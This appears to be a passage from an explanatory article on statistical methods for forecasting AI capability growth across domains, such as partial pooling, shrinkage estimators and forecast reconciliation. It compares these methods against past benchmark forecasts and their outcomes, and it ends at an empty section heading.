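A forecaster can extrapolate a domain's own growth rate or use the average rate of several domains. The domain's own rate is right on average, but it can be far off when it is estimated from only five or ten models. The average is steadier because errors in different domains partly cancel, but it is wrong for any domain that really grows faster or slower than the rest. Statisticians and economists faced the same choice long before AI benchmarks existed, and they usually use a weighted average of the two.

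### How noisy a short record is

A domain's growth rate is the slope of a line through its models' results, with the logarithm of the time horizon plotted against the release date. The standard error of that slope is

s = scatter / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where the scatter is how far results typically fall from the line, t is a model's release date and t̄ is the average release date. Suppose the scatter is one doubling. Five models released evenly over a year then give an s of about 1.3 doublings a year. Ten models over the same year give 1.0, while five models spread over three years give 0.4. A longer record therefore helps more than extra models, provided the growth rate didn't change along the way.

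An error of 1.3 is very large for a forecast. If the five models from a single year give an estimate of 3 doublings a year, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 5.5, which is 1.4-fold to 45-fold growth a year.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling mixes the domain's own rate with the average:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the domains' true growth rates, and s is the standard error of the domain's own estimated growth rate. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when domains differ more or the domain has a better record.

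In this invented example, the average domain grows by 2.4 doublings a year, and one domain's own record points to 4.0. The forecast for that domain is a weighted average of the two, with weight w = τ² / (τ² + s²) on its own record. Here τ is the standard deviation of true growth rates across domains, and s is the standard error of the domain's own estimate. If τ is 0.6 and s is 1.2, w is 0.36 / (0.36 + 1.44), or 0.2, and the forecast is about 2.7 doublings a year. If s is 0.2 instead, w is 0.9 and the forecast is about 3.8.

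| Method | Forecast if s = 1.2 | Typical error | Forecast if s = 0.2 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rate | 4.0 doublings (16×) | 1.2 | 4.0 doublings (16×) | 0.2 |
| Average rate | 2.4 doublings (5.3×) | 0.6 | 2.4 doublings (5.3×) | 0.6 |
| Partial pooling | 2.7 doublings (6.6×) | 0.54 | 3.8 doublings (14×) | 0.19 |

Partial pooling is only slightly more accurate than the better of the two simple methods in each case. Its main advantage is that the forecaster doesn't have to pick the right simple method. The gain is largest when s equals τ, where the typical error is 29% smaller than with either simple method.

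In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate τ. Measured rates vary more than true rates because they include measurement error, so

(spread of measured rates)² = τ² + s²

If the measured rates of eight domains have a standard deviation of 1.0 and each has a standard error of 0.8, the estimate of τ, the standard deviation of the true rates, is 0.6. But eight domains are too few to estimate a spread well, and the 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 1.9. For a domain with a standard error s of 1.2, the weight w on its own measured rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.7, so a forecaster should try several values of w.

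### Stein's estimator

The statistician Charles Stein found that mixing can beat separate estimates even without any assumption about how the true values are spread. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain the result and give this version, which pulls each measurement towards the group's average:

estimate = X̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/V)(X − X̄)

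X is one measurement in units of its standard error, X̄ is the average of all k measurements, and V is the sum of their squared distances from X̄. The factor in front of (X − X̄) serves as w but is calculated from the data alone. The result requires at least four quantities and independent, normally distributed errors of equal, known size. It applies to the total squared error, so individual estimates can get worse.

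Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of official attempts that produced a hit) after 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The formula gave the player's own record a weight of 0.21 and the group's average a weight of 0.79. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players.

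One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He started at .400 and hit .346 for the rest of the season. The formula predicted .290, which missed by slightly more than his early average did. Pooling could make the expected squared error for a single exceptional player up to 4.6 times as large.

Efron and Morris's remedy is to limit how far pooling can move an estimate. A limit of about 0.68 standard errors cut that worst case from 4.6 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the expected benefit. It also changed Clemente's prediction to .351, very close to what he went on to hit. The limit made the prediction for Thurman Munson worse, because it kept the prediction closer to his unlucky start of .178, and he then hit .316. In the invented AI example with an s of 1.2, the same limit would give a forecast of 3.2 doublings instead of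 2.7.

AI domains have records of very different lengths, so the errors in their estimates aren't equal. Efron and Morris handle unequal errors in a study of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The weight they give each city has the same form as w. The highest measured rate was 29% above what the residents' ages would predict, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Pooling cut that city's estimate to 3.5% above. The next highest rate was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points, and pooling cut that estimate only to 19%.

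Pooling therefore changed which city came first. A ranking of AI domains by measured growth has the same weakness because a domain with few results is more likely to reach the top by luck.

### What to pool

*Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2024) compared these methods on economic data. For house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas, forecasting each area from its own data alone was the least accurate method in more than half of the areas. Fully pooled forecasts had an average squared error 8% lower than these separate forecasts. Empirical Bayes, a form of partial pooling that estimates the weights from the data, beat the separate forecasts in over 90% of areas.

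Full pooling was riskier when forecasting 187 categories of US consumer prices. It gave the best forecast for 20% of the categories and the worst for 40%. Its largest errors were likely in categories that behaved very differently from the average. Separate forecasts were the worst for 44%. Empirical Bayes beat the separate forecasts in 98% of categories and was never the worst. AI forecasters can't expect results that consistent, because they have perhaps a dozen domains, rather than hundreds of series, from which to estimate the spread.

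In simulations by Pesaran and colleagues, full pooling gave the most accurate forecasts when every series followed the same equation. When the series differed only in level, methods that estimated a separate level for each but a shared response did well. Computer use may fit that second pattern, since its time horizons were far shorter than those in software but grew at a similar rate. A forecaster who pools growth rates should still start each domain from its own current level, because using an average starting level would add an error of several doublings.

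AI researchers already pool one noisy quantity across models, the slope β in METR's time-horizon formula. METR originally estimated it separately for each model. Nguyen and Fithian found that using one slope for all models and a separate ability for each predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures.

Pooling also made a more flexible curve practical. METR had tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, which predicted no better than a straight line with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian's curve did better, probably because all the models shared it. Similarly, pooling several domains might provide enough results to show whether growth is speeding up, even when a single domain has too few.

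### Separate rates with shared error estimates

Partial pooling is of little use when true growth rates differ enormously. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies and estimated a separate rate for each. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year and the cost of milk by about 2%, so an average rate would have been useless for both. From 38 years of data, the yearly fall in the logarithm of transistor cost was estimated at 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.04. When the spread of true rates (τ) is this large and the standard error (s) this small, the weight on a technology's own estimate (w) is almost 1.

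Farmer and Lafond pooled the forecast errors instead. They assumed that each technology's log cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error is then

K²(n + n²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, n is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The n term comes from future shocks, and the n²/m term comes from misjudging the rate. With five past changes, each contributes half of the squared error in a five-year forecast. In a 20-year forecast, misjudging the rate contributes 80%. (The formula treats K as known, and estimating it from a few years of data adds further error.)

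To test this, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the previous six years of costs for each. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because an unusually good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. The records were too short to measure this persistence for each technology, so they used one value for all of them, accepting some bias in return for less noise.

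Pooling the errors helps a forecaster judge how wide the range around each technology's central forecast should be, but it doesn't change the central forecast itself. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that they would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

An AI forecaster could do the same with quarterly data. Suppose shocks are typically 0.4 doublings a quarter, and the forecaster uses eight past quarters to predict the next eight. The typical error is 0.4 × √(8 + 8), or 1.6 doublings, so the horizon could easily be three times as long or a third as long as predicted. Persistent shocks would widen the range further. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. If AI is similar, forecasts for faster-improving domains need wider ranges.

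These results come from a favourable selection of technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop.

### An average that speeds up by itself

Combining domains before measuring growth can produce a trend that none of them follows. Suppose AI has a one-hour horizon in two domains, and the horizon doubles every 4 months in one and every 12 months in the other.

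| Years | Fast domain | Slow domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 64 hours | 4 hours | 34 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 512 hours | 8 hours | 260 hours | 64 hours |

The arithmetic mean grows 5-fold in the first year, 6.8-fold in the second and 7.6-fold in the third, although neither domain speeds up. The fast domain's share of the total rises from 50% at the start to 98% after three years, so the mean's growth approaches that domain's 8-fold rate.

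The geometric mean grows 4-fold every year because it averages the number of doublings in the two domains. The trend is steady but describes neither domain, since after two years the mean is a quarter of the fast domain's horizon and four times the slow one's. The mean also changes when researchers add a domain. If they add one with a one-minute horizon after the first year, it drops from 4 hours to 39 minutes, although no model has become worse.

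Ho and colleagues' capability index largely avoids both problems, because it tracks the logarithm of the time horizon and adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty. But extrapolating it gives a single trend for general capability, so a forecaster who applies that trend to biology or cyber security is fully pooling the domains.

### When a total is easier to predict than its parts

Economists have long disagreed about whether to forecast a total directly or add up forecasts of its parts. *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009) describes two cases, reported by Grunfeld and Griliches in 1960, in which an equation for the total explained more of the variation than equations for its parts. Grunfeld and Griliches argued that detailed data contain more errors, according to *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010).

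Averaging can produce such a result. Suppose 16 AI domains all share a yearly change with a variance of 1, and each also has its own random changes with a variance of 4. An equation that perfectly captures the shared change explains 20% of the variation in any one domain. Averaging the 16 domains cuts the variance of the random changes to 0.25, so the same equation explains 80% of the variation in the average, but it predicts a single domain such as biology no better than before. A close fit to an overall AI index is therefore a reason to trust forecasts of the index, but not forecasts of each domain.

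The equation for the total can also include the effect of a cause that is missing from the equations for the parts. Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, found that past growth explained only 2% to 4% of the differences in research spending, relative to output, between firms in the same industry, but 99% of the differences between the averages of four industries. Pakes attributed this gap to influences that all the firms in an industry share, which drop out of comparisons between those firms. The 99% is a weak result in itself because it rests on only four averages, but it shows how different the two comparisons can be. In AI, a better pretraining method could be such an influence, and a study that explained each domain's progress only by that domain's training data would miss it.

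How well a single equation works also depends on which parts it combines. Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) compared a single equation for total employment with separate equations for each industry, using data on 40 British industries. The single equation predicted slightly better within manufacturing, but the separate equations were much better across all the industries. By analogy, a forecaster has a stronger case for combining software with cyber security than for combining either with laboratory work.

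In Hyndman and colleagues' method, the forecaster predicts the total and each part independently, then splits the gap between the predicted total and the sum of the predicted parts evenly among all the forecasts. With k parts, the forecast for each part rises by gap / (k + 1) and the forecast for the total falls by the same amount.

For example, suppose separate trends predict 3.0 doublings in software and 1.0 in biology next year, while an overall index predicts 5.2 for the two combined. Splitting the gap of 1.2 equally among the three forecasts raises software to 3.4 and biology to 1.4, and lowers the total to 4.8. The method works on doublings because they can be added, but not on hours of time horizon, because a 64-hour horizon in software and a 4-hour one in biology don't make a 68-hour horizon overall.

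Hyndman and colleagues proved that this adjustment gives the smallest error variance of any unbiased linear combination. The proof assumes that the original forecasts are unbiased and that their errors add up the same way the quantities do. They also showed that forecasting only the total and dividing it in fixed proportions can't give unbiased forecasts for all the parts. On Australian tourism data, their method was more accurate on average than the older methods.

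An even split is a poor choice when some forecasts are much more reliable than others. In the example, biology's forecast rises by as much as software's, regardless of which has the better record. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, instead choose the adjustments that minimise the total variance of the errors. This requires estimating how large the errors are and how they are correlated, which is hard to do from a few years of AI results.

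### Shared shocks

Averaging over domains removes errors only if the errors are independent. In AI they often aren't, since one unusually good release can push up every domain's measured growth at once. If the errors in any two of k domains have a correlation of ρ, the domains contain as much information about the average rate as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine domains and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.8.

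Shared shocks can make a forecaster overconfident. They move all the domains together, so the measured rates can agree closely even when they are all too high. Partial pooling can separate real differences between domains from noise, but it can't correct an error in the average. Adding more domains tested on the same models won't remove that shared error either, so a forecast for any domain needs a margin for it.

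### Breaks in the trend

In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) identify unexpected shifts in a series' average level or long-run growth as the main cause of unusually bad economic forecasts. Some forecasting methods recover faster than others after a shift. Suppose a domain gains 2 doublings a year for three years and 4 in the fourth. The table shows each method's error for the fifth year, depending on whether the faster growth lasts.

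| Forecast for year five | Error if growth stays at 4 | Error if growth returns to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to all the year-end values | 2.4 doublings too low | 0.4 too low |
| Latest value plus the four-year average rate | 1.5 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Latest value plus the latest year's rate | 0 | 2.0 too high |

Starting a forecast from the latest value, as Farmer and Lafond do, avoids much of the error of a straight-line forecast if the change lasts, and adds little error if it doesn't. Relying on the latest year alone is much riskier.

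Other domains can help show whether a change is real. If one year's growth rate has a standard error of 1.2 doublings, a speed-up of 1.5 doublings in a single domain could easily be chance. The same average speed-up across nine domains with independent errors would be nearly four standard errors, which is strong evidence. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be only 1.7 standard errors.

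Pooling makes forecasts worse when a break in trend affects only one domain. If a developer starts training heavily for a neglected kind of work, a forecast that mixes in the average across domains will miss part of the resulting rise.

*Combining disaggregate forecasts or combining disaggregate information to forecast an aggregate* shows that a shift at the moment of forecasting changes how accurate the competing methods are, but not their relative accuracy. The possibility of a sudden break is therefore a reason to widen the range of a forecast for the total, but not to choose one of these methods over another.

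### Domains that aren't comparable

Partial pooling assumes that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing their results, the forecaster has no reason to expect one to grow faster than another. Tesla's driver-assistance system, at about 0.6 doublings a year, doesn't meet this condition because it isn't a language model. If that estimate had a standard error of 0.6, the invented average and spread used earlier would give a w of 0.5 and a forecast of 1.5 doublings. Progress in a different kind of system would then raise the predicted yearly growth from 1.5-fold to 2.8-fold.

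One solution is to pool only similar domains. Another is to replace the overall average with an expected rate based on what is known about the domain, such as

expected rate = a + b × (share of the work that a program can check)

Partial pooling then mixes the domain's own rate with this expected rate. But a dozen domains are too few to estimate b reliably, especially when the domains with good automatic checks also have the most data and investment.

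The forecast for a domain with no test results depends entirely on this assumption. The domain's w is 0, so the formula gives it the average rate of the tested domains, with a typical error of τ. That average is probably too high for untested work because of how researchers choose what to test. A forecast for nursing or management should start below the average and allow for an error larger than τ.

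## How past forecasts and backtests performed

How well partial pooling works depends on how much of their progress AI domains share. Researchers have tested this by hiding recent results from a forecasting method and having it predict them. Human forecasters have published predictions for specific benchmarks since 2021, and the deadlines for many of those predictions have passed.

### Why averages are easier to predict

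In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen tried to predict models' scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, from the computing power used to train them. According to the summary in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), he could predict the average score across tasks but not the scores on individual tasks.

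Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual tasks, as it did for the 16 invented domains above, but it doesn't make any single task easier to predict. The aggregate trend helps someone who cares about one task only if it predicts that task better than the task's own record does.

Results on easier tests might help when the task's own record contains little information. Ho and colleagues, citing Owen, note that forecasting is especially hard before a score begins its steep climb. If a score has stayed at 2% for a year, its record doesn't indicate when it will rise, but easier tests may show that the models are steadily improving.

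### Predicting one task from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tested whether scores on ordinary benchmarks could predict scores on harder tasks. They reduced the results of 77 models on common benchmarks to three principal components, which together explained about 97% of the variance. The first, a general ability, explained nearly 80%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. They then predicted a new task with

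log-odds of success = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

where S₁ to S₃ are a model's three component values, and α and the βs are specific to the task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 models trained with relatively little computing power and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers had called "emergent" because scores stayed near zero and then jumped. The formula often predicted where the jump would come, even from models that did only slightly better than chance, and was far more accurate than predictions based on training compute. On two benchmarks for AI agents, it predicted GPT-4's results from much weaker models. The formulas published in May 2024 also predicted the results of models released over the following months.

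The method could help in domains with few results. Ruan and colleagues predicted the effect of prompting techniques nearly as accurately with 12 well-chosen models as with all 47. A group with a new biology test could therefore estimate how its scores relate to general ability without running every model.

The formula predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on others, but not when a model with those scores will exist, so it can't show whether a domain's growth rate matches the average. A new technique can also change the formula's weights from those a forecaster has estimated using older models. For example, general knowledge and programming ability became better predictors of success on school mathematics problems when models wrote out their reasoning.

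### A benchmark's own record against a shared trend

Pimpale and colleagues did compare the two approaches on the same targets. They used 38 models and six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, reasoning, general knowledge and instruction-following. One method fitted an S-curve to each benchmark's own scores over time:

score = σ(a × date + b)

The alternative predicted general ability first and then converted it into a benchmark score:

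ability = c × date + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

For general ability, they tried both the first principal component of benchmark scores and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. They also tried training compute in place of the date.

To test the methods, the researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

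| Method | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |

When forecasts were based on the date, predicting through general ability cut the error by about a third. Averaging can't explain this, because both methods predicted individual benchmarks. This is the best evidence here for sharing information between domains, although the poor result for compute and Elo shows that sharing doesn't always help.

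The better method pools the benchmarks only partially. All six share one trend in ability, but each has its own difficulty and steepness, set by the parameters e and f. The method resembles those with separate levels and a shared response that did well in Pesaran and colleagues' simulations.

The test also favoured sharing because some of the test periods lasted only two months. If a domain grows by one doubling a year more than the average, a shared trend misses only a sixth of a doubling in two months, but a whole doubling in a year. Noise in a short record, however, causes errors in a separate trend's forecasts from the start. Separate trends could have done better in a longer test, but there were too few frontier models to run one.

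Ho and colleagues found a similar advantage when predicting METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship between their capability index and the horizons on about 60% of the models, then tested the fit on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than assigning every model the average, even though both it and METR's tasks test software skills. Six benchmarks beat the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so luck could explain their scores.

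None of these studies used partial pooling, and neither did Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, which fitted each measure separately. To test it directly, a forecaster could take a series of past dates, forecast each domain from its own rate, from the average rate and from a weighted mix of the two, and compare the errors one year after each date.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to forecast AI agents' scores on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking contests. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1.

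They made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The lower one assumed a simple agent set-up, and the higher one used the best published results. The set-up matters a great deal, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one. For January 2026, their lower forecasts were 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, and their higher forecasts were 87% and 66%. RE-Bench had no results from highly tuned agents, so they made only one forecast for it, a score of 0.73.

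In a survey, the website AI Digest asked people to predict results on the same benchmarks and two others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts of the survey's 421 participants and the actual results. The table uses the higher forecasts from Pimpale and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Best score, end of 2025 |
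|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | no forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | no forecast | 40.7% |

All three forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues use the same trend in Elo ratings. An error in that trend would have made them all too high or all too low, but the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high and the other two were too low. At least some of the error must have come from how they related general ability to scores on each benchmark.

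Faulty tasks may partly explain why the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect model would score 100%. Epoch AI cites error rates of 5% to 10%, though it doubts that these errors held scores down to about 80%. If the true maximum were 93% and nothing else changed, the forecast of 87% would become about 81%. All the models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve as many as all of them combined to match the forecast.

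The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, or about six tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted. When Pimpale and colleagues made the forecast, the best published agents had scored only a little higher than the simple one, and the researchers suspected that few people had tried to improve the agents. Later work on agents could have raised scores faster than general ability rose.

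The RE-Bench forecast relied on METR's scores for eight models, and METR hadn't put much effort into tuning its agents. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match the human expert around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best model passed the expert's level by the end of 2025, though testers ran it on only five of the seven problems. The interval included the right date, but it spanned almost eight years, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

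The survey's participants did much better on RE-Bench and were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, but they were off by 20 points on Cybench. Based on their written explanations, Epoch AI suggests two causes, neither of which has much to do with pooling. Many participants didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and many thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

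The survey also shows how much a measured growth rate can depend on its starting date. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. From before the announcement to the end of 2025, the best FrontierMath score rose by 3.5 log-odds units, compared with 2.1 for both Cybench and OSWorld. If the starting date is just after the announcement, the FrontierMath rise is only 0.8. Moving the starting date by a few weeks could therefore have led a forecaster to conclude that AI was improving much more slowly in mathematics than in cyber security, instead of much faster.

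### A software forecast worked by hand

METR's time horizons allow a similar check over a longer period. METR put o3, released in April 2025, at about 90 minutes, according to tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*. Opus 4.6 came out ten months later. A forecaster who knew the doubling time D, in months, would have predicted

horizon in February 2026 = 90 minutes × 2^(10/D)

The table applies this formula to several rates. The cyber rates are from Lyptus's series, and the general rate is from Ho and colleagues. They convert their capability trend into a doubling time of about 5 months, although their own formula gives about 4 months.

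| Rate used | Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 4.0 hours |
| Software, since 2024 | 4 months | 8.5 hours |
| Cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 3.0 hours |
| Cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 5.1 hours |
| General capability | 4 to 5 months | 6.0 to 8.5 hours |

METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Every forecast was too low, and the one based on software's long-run rate fell below the interval. Kwa and colleagues give o3 a horizon of 110 minutes instead of 90. Starting from 110 minutes raises the long-run software forecast to 4.9 hours, which is still below the interval, and the other software forecast to 10.4 hours.

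The choice of period mattered at least as much as the choice of domain. Using the recent rate instead of the long-run one multiplied the forecast by 2.1 in software and 1.7 in cyber. Using software's rate instead of cyber's multiplied it by 1.3 with the long-run rates and 1.7 with the recent ones. The general trend did better than software's long-run trend, but no better than software's recent trend.

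This is partly hindsight, because the cyber and general rates came out after April 2025. The faster software rate was already available then, but it rested on six data points, so a forecaster could reasonably have distrusted it. METR also measured the two models on different versions of its task suite.

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect a speed-up by simulating a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. It usually did so within two to three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38% of simulations that didn't contain one. On real data, they found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the doubling they were looking for. Extending their index's trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when every record-setting model was a reasoning model.

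A forecast based on a recent growth rate can also overshoot if the cause of that growth is temporary. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that growth would probably slow that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because developers could then no longer increase the computing power used for it faster than their total computing power.

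### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. One was for software and another for general capability. Because the same person made both on the same day, they allow a rare comparison of the two approaches.

Cotra based the software forecast on Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. For general capability, Cotra predicted that the best ECI score would rise from 154 to 169, close to the recent pace of 15.5 points a year.

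Cotra's general forecast implied more progress in software than the software forecast did. The software forecast had the time horizon rising from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours, which takes 2.3 doublings. The general forecast was a rise of 15 ECI points, which corresponds to about 3 doublings on Epoch AI's estimate of 5 points per doubling and would give a horizon of about 39 hours.

By March, Cotra considered 24 hours much too low. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and ten months remained. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours. Starting from 12 hours, a doubling time of 4 months would give 68 hours by December, and 3.6 months would give 82, so reaching more than 100 would require slightly faster growth.

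The general forecast was also too low, but it was closer. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up 20 points since January. That is about 4 doublings, which would correspond to a horizon of 77 hours. On this conversion, the general forecast missed by one doubling and the software forecast by 1.7. The comparison is only rough, because the conversion dates from the index's launch and METR's suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

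The starting point was also uncertain. On METR's original suite, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the central estimate, or more than two doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reduced that to 2.3 times. An error of that size in the starting measurement can matter as much as several months of growth.

Cotra's January post also covered five other kinds of work. For each, it listed an easier task that Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews these forecasts as of August.

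| Kind of work | Easier task | Harder task | Progress against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Done: hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Publishable research paper: arguably done | Well ahead |
| Playing games | Done: finished a Pokémon game | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done | Somewhat ahead |
| Designing games | Short visual novel: probably done | Ten hours of high-quality play: not done | Somewhat ahead |
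| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-quality short film: not done | Roughly on track |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off | Roughly on track |

Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. No category was clearly behind, which is consistent with a speedup in the part of progress that all domains share. But the gap between mathematics and logistics was so large that a single correction applied to all five categories would have been too small for mathematics and too large for logistics.

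The tasks also favour AI, because Cotra chose them partly for being easy to specify. Cotra made most of the judgments, with help from two AI models. "Probably done" is also a much looser standard than a benchmark score.

### Contests on mathematics and general knowledge

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains competition math problems, and MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects. The other two tested computer vision. The table shows the results for June 2022.

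| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.4 too low |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 0.1 too low |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.2 too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The platform limited how wide some forecasts could be, but that only partly explains the misses. Steinhardt also paid a well-regarded forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

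The contest's largest error was on MATH, and much of it came from a single model. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers published the result on the day the question closed. The forecast of 12.7% was therefore far too low, but one day earlier it would have been about six points too high.

The following year, Hypermind's forecast for MATH was reasonable, but the MMLU result was again far above its predicted range. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had personally registered, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, so some forecasters predicted both benchmarks well even though Hypermind missed on MMLU.

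Steinhardt was also largely right about why scores would rise. He predicted that MMLU scores would rise mostly because of general improvements to language models, while gains on MATH would depend more on training aimed at mathematics. GPT-4 then set the MMLU record without special training, and the MATH record of 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on mathematics. Forecasters could therefore rely heavily on the shared trend for MMLU, but for MATH they also had to guess whether anyone would do that extra training.

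A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
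|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions and were most surprised by the olympiad result. Their forecasts for mathematics weren't consistently worse than for other subjects, though, since superforecasters gave the MMLU score a lower probability than the MATH score.

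General caution about technology can't explain these errors, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 10,000 tonnes.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still didn't clearly beat the rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such a rule, so this result doesn't show that trend lines beat people on AI benchmarks in particular.

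### Which way the errors went

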